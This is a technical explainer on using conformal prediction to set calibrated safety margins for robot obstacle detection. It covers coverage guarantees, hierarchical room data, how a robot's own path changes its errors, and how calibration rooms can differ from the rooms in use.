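Robots that search for objects also need to recognise when an object isn't there. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) tested this on images from eight ScanNet apartments, with 100 searches in each. About 30% of the searches were for absent objects. SAM3, a recent version of SAM that accepts text, reported the object as absent in only 68% of these searches when it was run on every image. Each extra image gave it another chance to make a false detection.

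The researchers then used written descriptions of the images to select five candidates and ran SAM3 only on those. This raised the figure to 92.5%, but the system found only 63.8% of the objects that were present, down from 72.5%. On a real robot in a university building, the same method made one false detection in 15 searches for absent objects. The trade-off suits a search robot, which wastes a trip after a false detection, but the extra misses would be worse for a robot avoiding collisions.

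False detections vary widely between models. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) found that GLIP, an older open-vocabulary detector, reported about 21 people per image in outdoor scenes with nobody in them. The mapping system that recorded the server rack as computer towers rarely reported objects that weren't there. In a laboratory, it found 35 of 44 objects, and most of those it missed were small or thin, so it might also miss a folded drying rack.

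A robot can also accept many detections and then check them with a second sensor. The robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) uses a confidence threshold of 0.1 for people and 0.4 for objects, then removes detections of people that don't match anything in the depth image. Applied to obstacles, the same check could discard a correctly detected glass door, because the depth camera may not register the glass.

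### Geometry without names

A robot can avoid a drying rack without recognising it. If a depth camera measures a surface 2 m ahead, software can mark that spot as occupied without a detector or a list of categories. Dixit and colleagues note that their calibration also works for occupancy models, as long as adjusting a single number steadily enlarges the occupied space. This number could be a threshold on the model's confidence that each point is occupied.

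An occupancy model avoids some of the failures in which a detector draws no box around an object, because it gives an occupancy value for every point in the room. If the model gives an unfamiliar rack an intermediate value, a lower threshold can mark the rack as occupied. But if it gives the rack a value as low as that of empty floor, any threshold low enough to mark the rack as occupied will also mark the floor as occupied.

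Object labels can still matter if the planner uses them to decide where the robot should walk. *OneOcc* (2025), an occupancy model for legged robots, labelled large areas of vegetation as pavement in a scene recorded at dusk in the rain, although its shape estimates were reasonably accurate.

Glass remains a problem for maps built from depth readings. A sensor pointed at glass may return no reading, or it may measure the distance to the wall behind, which makes the glass look like free space. A missing reading is safer if the software marks the area as unknown and the planner stays out of it. Zheng and colleagues note that lidar detects glass reliably only at close range and nearly head-on. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (2025) adds an ultrasonic sensor to a drone's depth camera to help find glass.

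A learned model may also fill in surfaces the camera never measured. *Robust Robotic Exploration and Mapping Using Generative Occupancy Map Synthesis* (2025) presents SceneSense, which predicts the unobserved parts of a map from patterns in its training data. The predictions helped a robot get through narrow hallways, but the paper leaves to future work a planner that can distinguish predicted from observed space. If the model predicts empty floor behind a sofa, a planner without this ability may treat the guess as a measurement.

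The ground truth can contain the same kind of guess. *LegoOcc++* (2026) explains that the ground truth in Occ-ScanNet, an indoor occupancy dataset, is built from depth scans, automatic scene completion and computer models of furniture fitted to the scans. The "true" shape of an object's hidden side may therefore come from a standard furniture model. If an engineer calibrated on such rooms, a perception model that predicted the same standard shape would get a low error score, and the resulting margin could be too small for a real object that extends further.

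## How conformal calibration sets a safety margin from sample rooms

Once engineers know where every obstacle stands in the calibration rooms, they only need to sort the rooms' scores and pick one to compute the margin. Statisticians call this version, which uses separate training and calibration data, split conformal prediction. The method works for any detector, however inaccurate.

### The algorithm

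1. Fix the perception model and the rule for scoring its errors.
2. Run the model in each of the N calibration rooms and compute the scores $U_1$ to $U_N$.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Compute $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up, and set q to the k-th smallest score. If k is larger than N, no finite margin is large enough.
5. When the robot is in use, enlarge every predicted obstacle by q on each side.

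With N = 400 and ε = 0.15, (N + 1)(1 − ε) is 340.85, so the margin is the 341st smallest score. If no two scores are equal, 59 of the 400 rooms have scores above it.

An engineer choosing between detectors should compare them in some rooms and calibrate the better one in others. Suppose the engineer instead runs two detectors in the same 400 rooms, keeps the one with the smaller average error, and uses the margin already computed for it. Angelopoulos and colleagues give this as a case where the guarantee no longer holds. The chosen detector may have won partly because those rooms suited it, in which case its error scores there are lower than they would be in new rooms.

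### Why the margin covers a new room

Let $U_{N+1}$ be the score of the next room the robot enters. The margin is large enough whenever $U_{N+1} \le q$. To prove that this happens with probability at least 1 − ε, assume again that no two scores are equal.

1. Add $U_{N+1}$ to the calibration scores and rank all N + 1 of them from the smallest.
2. The new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N + 1. *This is the line that uses exchangeability.*
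3. If the new score has rank k or lower, at most k − 1 calibration scores are below it, so the k-th smallest calibration score, q, is above it. If its rank is higher than k, at least k calibration scores are below it, so q is too small. The margin is therefore large enough exactly when the new score's rank is at most k.
4. The probability of this is k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε because of how step 4 of the algorithm defines k.

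For 400 rooms, the probability is 341/401, or 85.04%. Ties between scores can only increase it. If the calibration rooms are all in a hotel and the new room is an office, line 2 is false, and the other lines do not correct for this.

The "+1" in the formula accounts for the new room. Leaving it out makes little difference with 400 rooms but a larger one with ten. For 85% coverage with ten rooms, the formula selects the tenth smallest score. An engineer who left out the "+1" and covered 85% of the ten rooms would choose the ninth, and the probability of covering an eleventh room would be 9/11, or 82%.

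The same argument sets the minimum number of calibration rooms. With five rooms, the new room has a one in six chance (17%) of being the worst of the six. That exceeds an allowed failure rate of 15%, so even the largest of the five scores is not a safe enough margin. With six rooms, the chance falls to one in seven (14%). In general, a finite margin needs at least (1 − ε)/ε rooms, where ε is the allowed failure rate. This means 6 rooms at ε = 0.15 and 99 at ε = 0.01.

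### The calibration set in hand

The 85.04% figure is an average over the random choice of both the calibration rooms and the new room, which statisticians call a marginal guarantee. Engineers usually calibrate once and use the same q in every room the robot enters. If the 400 calibration rooms happened to be easy ones, q will be too small for as long as they use it.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that the method also gives a guarantee for the calibration set the engineer actually has (a dataset-conditional guarantee). This requires the rooms to be independent draws from one distribution. The coverage of a margin then varies from one calibration set to another according to a known formula:

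$$P(U_{N+1} \le q \mid U_1, \dots, U_N) \sim \text{Beta}(k,\ N+1-k)$$

This holds exactly if the scores vary continuously, and otherwise coverage tends to be higher. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives a short proof that replaces each calibration score with the share of all possible rooms that score no higher. These shares behave like N random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The coverage of q is the k-th smallest share, which follows the Beta distribution.

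For the 341st of 400 scores, coverage follows a Beta(341, 60) distribution, with a mean of 85.04% and a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. About 90% of calibration sets would therefore give coverage between 82% and 88%.

We can find how often the coverage is below 85% by counting "hard" rooms, the 15% of all possible rooms with the highest scores. A sample of 400 contains 60 hard rooms on average. Since q is the 341st smallest score, 59 rooms score above it, and q is too small whenever the sample contains 59 or fewer hard rooms, which has a probability of about 48%. Nearly half of the engineers who followed the standard recipe would therefore have a margin that covers less than 85% of rooms, though usually only slightly less.

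An engineer who wants 99% confidence that the margin covers at least 85% of rooms has to choose a higher-ranked score. The 356th smallest score gives too small a margin if the sample contains 44 or fewer hard rooms, which has a probability of 1.3%. For the 357th, this happens with 43 or fewer hard rooms, which has a probability of 0.8%, so the 357th is the lowest-ranked score that meets the 99% requirement. The ordinary algorithm selects the same score when run with a stricter failure rate of 0.11, since 401 × 0.89 = 356.89, which rounds up to 357. Dixit and colleagues used this kind of adjustment for the Go1, also with 99% confidence.

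Vovk also gives a simpler adjustment, which subtracts $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2N}$ from ε, where δ is the accepted chance of a bad calibration set. With δ = 0.01 and 400 rooms, this lowers ε from 0.15 to 0.074 and selects the 372nd score, giving a margin that is valid but wider than necessary.

| Allowed failure rate ε | Fewest rooms, average guarantee | Fewest rooms, 99% confidence | Score to use from 400 rooms, average guarantee | Score to use from 400 rooms, 99% confidence |
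|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6 | 29 | 341st | 357th |
| 0.05 | 19 | 90 | 381st | 390th |
| 0.01 | 99 | 459 | 397th | None |

The last entry is "None" because a sample of 400 rooms has a 1.8% chance of including none of the hardest 1% of rooms, which is more than the 1% chance that the engineer accepts. Without any of those rooms, even the largest score in the sample might be too small.

This second guarantee requires more than exchangeability. Suppose a hotel has 401 rooms and an engineer calibrates in 400 of them, chosen at random. All 401 rooms are exchangeable, so the average guarantee holds for the one left over. But once the engineer has chosen the 400, the margin either covers the remaining room or doesn't, so the coverage for that calibration set is either 0% or 100%. A stricter rank can't bring it close to 85%.

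Coverage measured in a test varies even more than the true coverage. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the exact distribution of the measured coverage for any number of test cases. With 400 calibration rooms and 100 test rooms, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about four points, so a result of 80% would not be strong evidence of a problem.

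### Why N counts rooms and not views

A robot that records each of the 400 rooms from 400 positions collects 160,000 views. An engineer could score every view separately and sort all the scores, but scores from the same room would not be independent. All the views of a room show the same furniture, surfaces and lighting, so a room that causes large errors from one position often does so from others.

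Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) illustrate the problem in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* using children sampled from several classrooms. Children in the same classroom tend to resemble each other, so a child from a new classroom is not exchangeable with the children already sampled. Similarly, a view of a new room is not exchangeable with the 160,000 views of the sample rooms.

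In an extreme case, an engineer has 400 views of each of five rooms, and the detector's error within a room is the same from every position. With ε = 0.01, the formula selects the 1,981st of the 2,000 scores, so calibration appears to work. But the scores take only five different values, and the selected one belongs to the worst room. A sixth room has a one in six chance of being worse than all five, so the failure rate is about 17% instead of 1%.

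With 400 rooms, the average coverage of a view drops much less. Results by Lee and colleagues imply that if every room contributes equally many views, the coverage for one random view of a new room is at most about 0.2 percentage points below 85%. Treating the data as 160,000 independent samples still makes the margin look far more certain for new rooms than it is, because only 400 rooms were drawn. With 160,000 independent samples, the standard deviation of the coverage would be below 0.1 points, but with 400 rooms it can be as high as 1.8 points.

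Lee and colleagues propose hierarchical conformal prediction for data with multiple views per room. The method gives each of the N calibration rooms a weight of 1/(N + 1), divided equally among its views, so a room with 1,000 views has the same total weight as a room with ten. The remaining 1/(N + 1) represents the new room, whose unknown score is treated as infinite. The margin is the smallest value for which the scores at or below it have a total weight of at least 1 − ε.

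In simulations with a target coverage of 80%, the method covered 85.5% of new cases when calibrated on only ten groups of two observations each. Pooling the groups without reserving any weight for the new group covered 76.6%. With 50 groups of five, the figures were 81.3% and 79.5%. The choice of method therefore matters most when there are few groups.

This guarantee applies to only one view of a new room, so it is too weak for a robot that takes a new reading every half second. If 15% of the views in every room left part of a chair uncovered, the guarantee would still hold, but almost every run would include at least one such view. The Go1's map would then keep the false free space for the rest of the run.

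*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a stronger version. For each of the 400 rooms, the engineer finds the margin that would cover a chosen share of the room's views, such as 95%, and then takes the 341st smallest of these margins. With probability at least 85%, that margin covers at least 95% of the views in a new room. The remaining 5% could still include a view in which the robot misses a chair in its path. The Go1's score avoids this by using the worst view in each room. Since each room then contributes a single number, the ordinary proof applies however closely the views are related.

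The two hierarchical methods also make different assumptions about the views. Lee and colleagues' method requires the views within a room to be exchangeable. A robot's views usually aren't, because the first is always from the doorway and each later one is close to the one before. Duchi and colleagues' method requires only the rooms to be exchangeable.

A robot may already have a few labelled views of the new room, for example because an engineer measured one corner of it. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method of Lee and colleagues to use these views. The engineer can't just add them to the calibration data, because the new room has a fixed, small number of views and the other rooms don't. The extended method therefore assigns the new room the size of a randomly chosen calibration room, drops that room from the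 calibration, and treats the scores of the views still to come as unknown. The average guarantee then holds for the next view. This guarantee again assumes that the views within a room are independent draws, so the method would suit randomly chosen positions better than a continuous walk.

The same reasoning applies to buildings. If the 400 rooms come from ten buildings, 40 from each, and the robot is going to an eleventh, the independent units are the ten buildings. Ten is enough for a finite margin at ε = 0.15, but ε = 0.05 requires at least 19 buildings, no matter how many rooms each has.

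### What the guarantee leaves out

Coverage of 85% is an average over rooms, so the failures can be concentrated in one kind of room. Suppose 10% of rooms have a glass partition, and the margin fails in all of them but holds in 94.5% of the others. Overall coverage is still 85%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25.

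The guarantee doesn't apply to particular objects either. If few calibration rooms contained a bar stool, the margin could fail whenever there is one.

The 85% refers to rooms drawn from the distribution, not to days of operation. A robot that spends a year in one unchanging room has drawn only one room, so if the margin is too small for that room, it is too small every day. Even if the coverage is exactly 85%, a delivery robot that enters 20 independently drawn rooms in a day has a 96% chance of entering at least one where the margin is too small.

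### Why no method can guarantee coverage in every room

A better guarantee would hold for the room the robot is in, given what its camera records there. Statisticians call this input-conditional coverage. Vovk, Barber and colleagues, and Angelopoulos and colleagues all present versions of a proof that no useful method can provide it without assumptions about the distribution of rooms.

Suppose a method guarantees 85% coverage for every possible depth scan, whatever the distribution of rooms. Any one exact scan of an empty floor has a probability of effectively zero, because detailed scans almost never repeat. Suppose the distribution then changes so that one room in a million produces exactly this scan but contains a glass table, invisible to the camera, at an arbitrarily chosen spot. There is a 0.04% chance that a set of 400 calibration rooms includes such a room, so the engineer almost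 certainly gets the same kind of data as before.

In the altered distribution, this scan always comes with a table at the chosen spot, so the method must mark the spot as occupied at least 85% of the time. Because the method can't distinguish the two distributions, it must mark the spot as occupied almost as often in the original one, where there is no table. Making the altered rooms even rarer shrinks this difference to zero, so the 85% minimum applies to the original distribution too. The spot was arbitrary, so the same argument applies to every spot inside and outside the room. A method that enlarges boxes would therefore need an infinite margin in at least 85% of calibrations.

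Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that a method that gives this guarantee for every distribution has to return useless answers even for ordinary ones. Duchi and colleagues extend the impossibility to guarantees for each environment. An engineer can avoid it by assuming that similar scans have similar errors, but can't confirm from the 400 rooms that this assumption holds everywhere, and it fails for the glass table.

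A weaker aim is to guarantee 85% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of rooms, however anyone defines the group. Allowing an overall failure rate of only 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 achieves this, because even if all the failures fell in one such group, they would affect at most 15% of its rooms. With 400 rooms, this means using the 395th smallest score, which may well come from a room with a missed object. Barber and colleagues proved that no method that protects every such group can do essentially better than this crude solution.

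Guarantees are much easier to obtain for a short list of groups chosen in advance. Vovk describes a version of conformal calibration that calibrates each group separately. If 80 of the 400 rooms are kitchens, the margin for kitchens is the 69th smallest of their 80 scores, and it covers at least 85% of new kitchens on average. The robot must be able to tell which group a room belongs to, and the engineer must define the groups without using the scores that set the margins.

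In *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, Marques and Berenson (2026) use this approach to predict a robot's next position on surfaces such as ice. They use part of the data to train a decision tree that groups situations with similar errors, and the rest to set a separate threshold for each group. The robot can then apply the right threshold in a place it has never visited, provided the new data are exchangeable with the calibration data.

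Smaller groups make the guarantee more specific to the room the robot is in, but they leave fewer rooms for calculating each margin. If an engineer divided the 400 rooms evenly into 100 types, each type would have four rooms, but a finite margin at ε = 0.15 requires at least six.

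## How the robot's own movements invalidate a calibration

A margin can fail even in a room from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. The detector's error depends on where the camera is, which depends on the robot's path. If an engineer measures errors along the robot's usual paths and then adds a margin, the robot takes different paths and the errors change.

### How a new margin leads to new viewpoints

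Suppose an engineer runs the robot through many rooms with no margin and scores each reading separately. In 90% of the readings, every visible chair is at least two metres away, and the boxes must grow by 0.2 m to cover the chairs. In the other 10%, the robot is close to a chair, the camera captures only part of it, and the boxes must grow by 0.6 m. With ε = 0.15, the margin is 0.2 m, which covers 90% of readings.

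The engineer then switches the margin on:

1. Every box on the map grows by 0.2 m on each side.
2. Some gaps between chairs become too narrow for the robot.
3. The planner chooses a different path, which runs along the wall and close behind several chairs.
4. Half of the readings now come from close range.
5. The margin covers 50% of readings instead of 90%.

The detector, the rooms and the error at each position are the same as before, and only the mix of positions has changed. Mei and colleagues compare this to a known problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to steer from recordings of an expert. Once the program steers by itself, small mistakes take it to positions the expert never visited, and the recordings don't show what to do there.

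The engineer could record new readings along the new paths and recalibrate. In this example, that would raise the margin to 0.6 m, which would close more gaps and change the paths again. Repeated recalibration is not guaranteed to reach a stable margin.

The readings in this example aren't exchangeable, even though the rooms still are, because the calibration readings came from paths planned without a margin and later readings come from paths planned with one.

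### Scoring each room by its worst position

The Go1's calibration avoids the problem by scoring rooms in a way that doesn't depend on the path. Let $u_i(s)$ be the distance by which the boxes predicted from position s in room i must grow to enclose every visible chair. The room's score is the largest of these distances over a fixed list of positions S:

$$U_i = \max_{s \in S} u_i(s)$$

If a new room's score is at most q, the enlarged boxes are big enough from every position in S, and so along every path through those positions. The formula for a room's score doesn't include the planner, so changing the robot's path can't change the score. The scores of the 400 calibration rooms and the new room therefore remain exchangeable, even though q influences where the robot walks.

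Scoring each room by its worst position widens the margin. In the example above, a room with a single position that needs 0.6 m would score 0.6 m, even if the robot never went there. For the Go1's detector, the worst-case scores gave a margin of 0.75 m. When the researchers instead limited the error rate averaged over rooms and positions, the margin was only 0.05 m.

The score counts only what the camera could have recorded, so for each position the software removes from the ground truth any part of a chair that is hidden or outside the field of view. Without this step, the score would mostly reflect how often one chair hides another. The planner therefore has to keep the robot away from anything the camera hasn't yet observed.

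*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) applies the same reasoning to maps that label each cell, for example as "grass" or "road". Its score must account for labelling errors along any path the robot might take, because a score based on one path would give a guarantee only for that path.

### From correct boxes to a safe run

Mei and colleagues prove two propositions, one about perception and one about collisions.

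**Proposition 1.** With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration rooms, the enlarged boxes fully cover every visible obstacle from every position in S in at least a fraction 1 − ε of new rooms.

The researchers set δ = 0.01. The proof uses the dataset-conditional guarantee because the new room's score is at most q exactly when, from every position in S, the boxes cover every visible obstacle.

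**Proposition 2.** If the robot combines these boxes with the Go1's map rule and a safe planner, then with the same probability 1 − δ, it collides in at most a fraction ε of new rooms.

The second proof assumes that the robot moves through a room where the margin is large enough. Let $\hat{O}_t$ be the space inside the enlarged boxes at time $t$, $O_t$ the occupied space on the map, and $F_t$ the free space on the map.

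1. Each $\hat{O}_t$ contains every obstacle visible at that moment.
2. The map keeps a spot as occupied only if the new reading also marks it as occupied, so $O_{t+1} = O_t \cap \hat{O}_{t+1}$. If both sets contain an obstacle, so does their intersection.
3. The software adds a spot to the free space only if the camera could observe it and it isn't in $O_{t+1}$. It never removes a spot from the free space. No obstacle therefore ever lies in $F_t$.
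4. The planner keeps the robot inside $F_t$ and rejects any movement that would make a collision unavoidable, so the robot doesn't collide.

A chair that goes out of view may drop out of $O_t$, because the latest boxes don't include it. Its spot then becomes unknown rather than free, and the planner avoids both unknown and occupied space.

The intersection in step 2 makes the wide margin workable. Suppose a chair is 0.5 m wide, and one reading places its box 0.3 m too far left and another 0.3 m too far right. With q = 0.75 m, each enlarged box is 2 m wide, but their overlap is only 1.4 m wide and still contains the chair. A box around empty floor can disappear once a later reading doesn't repeat it. The intersection recovers space only where readings disagree, so if both readings had placed the chair's box exactly right, the overlap would have stayed 2 m wide.

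### Why every reading has to be right

Space marked as free on the map stays marked as free, so a low error rate per reading does not ensure a low error rate over a whole run. Suppose each reading has an independent 1% chance of leaving part of a chair uncovered. A 30-second run with two readings per second contains 60 readings, so there is a 45% chance that at least one of them removes part of a chair from the map. Readings from neighbouring positions tend to fail together, so the real figure would probably be lower, but it could still be far above 1%.

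An engineer could require several free readings before the map clears a spot. The map would then tolerate an isolated error, but the enlarged boxes would shrink more slowly and the robot might not find a path in time. Mei and colleagues use the faster rule and rely on the worst-case score to limit how often any reading is wrong.

### What the propositions assume

The rooms must be independent draws from one distribution, and obstacles must not move. If somebody pushes a chair onto a spot that the map already marks as free, the map will keep marking it as free for the rest of the run.

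The robot must also estimate its own position. A 10 cm error in that estimate shifts every box on the map by 10 cm, and a calibration that uses exact positions doesn't measure that error.

The list S is finite because nobody can test every position in a room. The planner builds its paths from the same list, which keeps the robot near positions that the calibration covered. But the robot may take a reading between two of these positions. The error will usually be similar to the error at those positions, though it could change abruptly if a small movement hides most of a chair behind another chair.

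Each entry in S includes a position and a velocity. For faster runs, Mei and colleagues kept the positions, raised the velocities and reused the margin. This assumes that the depth readings don't get worse as the robot speeds up.

The proof can cover sensor noise if the noise is treated as part of the room, with a fixed error for each position. Noise that changes from moment to moment is harder to include. A robot that pauses in one place could get a good reading followed by a bad one, and the map would keep the space that the bad reading marked as free. The researchers suggest adding the time step to the robot's state, but they did not work this out in detail.

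### The simulations

The main simulations used 3DETR, a pre-trained network that predicts boxes from a point cloud. After calibrating in 400 rooms, the researchers tested the robot in 100 new rooms from the same simulator. They counted a misdetection if the map's free space overlapped a real chair at any time during a run.

At every setting tested, the misdetection rate stayed below the allowed rate ε with the worst-case margin and exceeded it with the averaged margin. The averaged margin also did worse in trials on the physical robot.

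In another test, the researchers changed the planner but kept the margins. The planner chooses its temporary goals by the cost of reaching them and the distance that would remain. The researchers first weighted the two terms equally, then gave the remaining distance ten times as much weight. They measured the change in viewpoints with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the positions the robot visited and those in the calibration sample. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

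| Margin | Weight on remaining distance | Divergence | Rooms with a misdetection (%) | Rooms with a collision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 1 | 2.09 | 54 | 14 |
| Averaged | 10 | 2.72 | 64 | 2 |
| Worst-case | 1 | 1.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-case | 10 | 2.04 | 2 | 0 |

The gap between the two margins is far too large to be due to chance, but closed-loop shift isn't its only possible cause. The averaged margin allows errors in 15% of views, while the test counts rooms with at least one error. Even if the robot's positions were distributed exactly as in the calibration sample, a run of several dozen readings could easily include an error.

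Changing the planner weight isolates the effect of the path better, but the evidence is weaker. Misdetections with the averaged margin rose from 54% to 64%. With 100 rooms per setting, that ten-point difference has a standard error of about seven points if the two sets of runs are independent, so it could be due to chance. The results are consistent with the argument that a new path brings new errors, but the support for that argument is mainly theoretical.

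With the averaged margin, collisions fell from 14% to 2% as misdetections rose, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. Mei and colleagues don't explain it. The new weight may have produced paths that happened to avoid the chairs missing from the map. An engineer who counted only collisions would have concluded that the second planner setting was much safer, although the robot's map was wrong in about two-thirds of the rooms.

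The paper's figures are not entirely consistent. Two other tables report misdetections in 7% of rooms for the worst-case margin of 0.75 m, instead of 0% or 2%, though all three rates are below the 15% limit. Another table implies that the averaged margin led to collisions in 1% of rooms at ε = 0.15, compared with 14% here.

The number of positions in S is also unclear, since the main text gives 400 and the appendix 2,000. In the appendix, a list of 1,050 positions gave a margin of 0.71 m, and the robot reached its goal in 47% of rooms. The figures were 0.69 m and 57% with 1,500 positions, and 0.75 m and 90% with 2,000. The researchers suspect that the planner had difficulty finding paths through the shorter lists. Adding positions to an existing list can never lower a room's worst error, so the slightly lower margin at 1,500 suggests that they sampled each list separately.

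### Replacing boxes with an occupancy model

A square chair 0.5 m wide that stands at 45 degrees to the walls needs a box 0.71 m wide, even before any margin is added. When Mei and colleagues rotated the simulated chairs at random and calibrated with more positions, the margin rose to 1.10 m on each side of the box. That margin would widen a 0.5 m box to 2.7 m, about a third of the width of the room.

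The researchers compared this with the occupancy model NU-MCC, where q is the largest estimated distance to a surface at which a point still counts as occupied. A room's score is the smallest threshold at which, for every position in S, the occupied points cover every chair visible from that position. They used 300 calibration rooms and 812 positions.

Both propositions still hold if raising q only adds occupied space. NU-MCC normally finishes by moving the selected points onto the estimated surface, which can break this condition, so the researchers left that step out. They also rescaled the distances, so this q is a threshold on the model's output and can't be compared with a box margin in metres.

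In 100 test rooms, both calibrated systems kept their misdetection rates below 15%, and the robot reached its goal more often with the occupancy model. The paper reports this gain as 46% in its abstract and 40% in its results, but does not specify whether these are percentage points. In one illustrated room, the robot got stuck when using the enlarged boxes but had a safe path with the calibrated occupancy model. With its default threshold, the same model marked too much space as free, and the robot hit an obstacle.

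### Reweighting the calibration data

A margin based on the worst-case score covers every path, including many the robot will never take. Engineers may be able to use a narrower margin if they can work out how the path changes the mix of viewpoints. In the opening example, close-range readings rose from 10% to 50% of the total and distant readings fell from 90% to 50%. Knowing this, an engineer could weight each close-range calibration score by 5 and each distant one by 0.56. The close-range scores would then carry half the total weight, and the margin would rise from 0.2 m to 0.6 m.

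*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) formally defines this kind of loop. In feedback covariate shift, earlier data influence which inputs come next, but the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. In protein design, for example, researchers use a model trained on measured proteins to choose which ones to measure next.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to many rounds of feedback. Ordinary conformal prediction treats every ordering of the data as equally likely. The paper's general version calculates how likely each ordering is and weights the scores accordingly, so in theory it doesn't require exchangeability. This is impractical because there are too many orderings, about 40 million for just ten calibration points and one new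 point.

Under feedback covariate shift, the relation between inputs and answers doesn't change, so it cancels out of the calculation and only the probabilities with which the system chose each input remain. Prinster and colleagues shorten the calculation by using only the last few rounds. In simulated protein design with a neural network, versions that used three or four rounds kept their target coverage for all ten rounds, while standard conformal prediction lost coverage. But some of the prediction intervals were infinitely wide because the system had chosen inputs too far from its calibration data.

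The method is hard to apply to a robot in a new room because the robot's chance of reaching a given viewpoint depends on a layout it hasn't yet mapped. In the protein experiments, by contrast, the system chose each input from a known list with known probabilities. The guarantee also covers one prediction at a time, but the Go1's map needs every reading in a run to be right.

Reweighting can work well when engineers know the shift. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested it on recordings of a robot arm, using a fixed model that predicted what the camera would record after each movement. They calibrated the model mainly on small movements and tested it mainly on large ones. Prediction sets designed to cover 90% of outcomes covered only 55.0% without reweighting and 90.9% after reweighting with estimated weights.

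After the correction, a few large movements had most of the weight, so the 500 calibration examples carried only as much information as about 73 equally weighted ones. The researchers created the shift by resampling 192 recorded movements, which ensured that the relation between input and outcome stayed the same. The test therefore shows that the correction works when this relation is stable, but not how often it is stable when a real robot changes its behaviour.

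*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) also treats the change in visited states as covariate shift. It divides the possible inputs into regions and limits the effect of the shift within each one.

### Limiting how much the behaviour changes

Engineers can also restrict the new behaviour so that the old data remain informative. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy known to be safe and a new one that performs better but is untested. The method limits how many times more likely the new policy can be to take any action than the safe policy is, and uses data from the safe policy to set that limit.

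Earlier weighted methods cover a policy fixed in advance, and their guarantee no longer holds if the robot uses the prediction sets to choose its policy. A navigation planner does this whenever it plans a path around enlarged boxes. The worst-case score avoids this problem because it covers all positions in S at once, whichever path the planner chooses.

Prinster and colleagues tested their method on medical question answering, active learning and molecular design, where a model assigns a probability to each possible action. Many robot planners instead take the lowest-cost path. If the new planner always takes a path that the old one never took, no finite limit on the ratio would allow that path, so engineers would have to add randomness to the planner.

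### When people respond to the robot

The robot's path can also change the obstacles. A chair stays where it is when a robot approaches, but a person may step aside, stop or speed up. The largest error over a fixed list of positions is then not enough, because the person's movements depend on the robot's whole approach.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The safe distance around a pedestrian depends on how the pedestrian moves, which depends on the vehicle's plan, which depends on the safe distance. Their method works in rounds:

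1. Start with a distance large enough to be safe, such as 2 m around the pedestrian's predicted path.
2. Run the resulting plan repeatedly and record how far pedestrians stray from the prediction.
3. Compute a conformal margin from these recordings, which is valid for the current plan.
4. Add an allowance for how much pedestrians could change their behaviour under the next plan.
5. Update the plan with the new distance and repeat.

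The allowance is proportional to the largest change in the vehicle's control commands, so a small update needs a small allowance. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) similarly adds an offset before applying one policy's margin to the next policy.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method in case studies with a car and a pedestrian and with a quadcopter. The guarantee requires a known limit on how strongly people react to a change in the robot's motion. A limit estimated from calm office workers might be too low for a startled visitor. The method also needs a safe starting distance. Engineers can choose a large one on an open road, but in a corridor 1.8 m wide, a distance of 2 m around one person would leave the robot no path. The robot could then never collect the data needed to reduce that distance.

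## When the rooms in use differ from the calibration rooms

Scoring each room by its worst position keeps the guarantee valid when the robot changes its path, but the calibration rooms and the rooms in use must still come from the same distribution.

### How a calibration sample becomes unrepresentative

Engineers can calibrate only in rooms where they can measure the position of every object, so they tend to choose rooms that are easy to get into, such as their own laboratory or colleagues' flats.

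*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar shortcut on US election data. A county's time zone may affect when it reports its votes on election night. To imitate a forecaster who has only the early results, the researchers fitted and calibrated a model on the 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone. The model predicted the change in the Democratic vote between 2016 and 2020. Its prediction intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, but they did so in only 74.3% of the other 1,957 counties.

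Simulated rooms are convenient for calibration, and Dixit and colleagues allow them if they represent the rooms in use. But the Go1's simulated rooms were furnished with chairs, so they could not be used to test how well the detector works around cables or glass.

A robot may also move to a new kind of building or a new country. If a company calibrates its robots in Swedish flats and then starts selling them in Japan, the furniture, room sizes and building materials may all change at once.

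Even within one city, customers can differ from test volunteers. Volunteers may tidy up before the engineers visit, and they may be less likely to have small children. If so, customers' floors will have more toys than the calibration rooms did.

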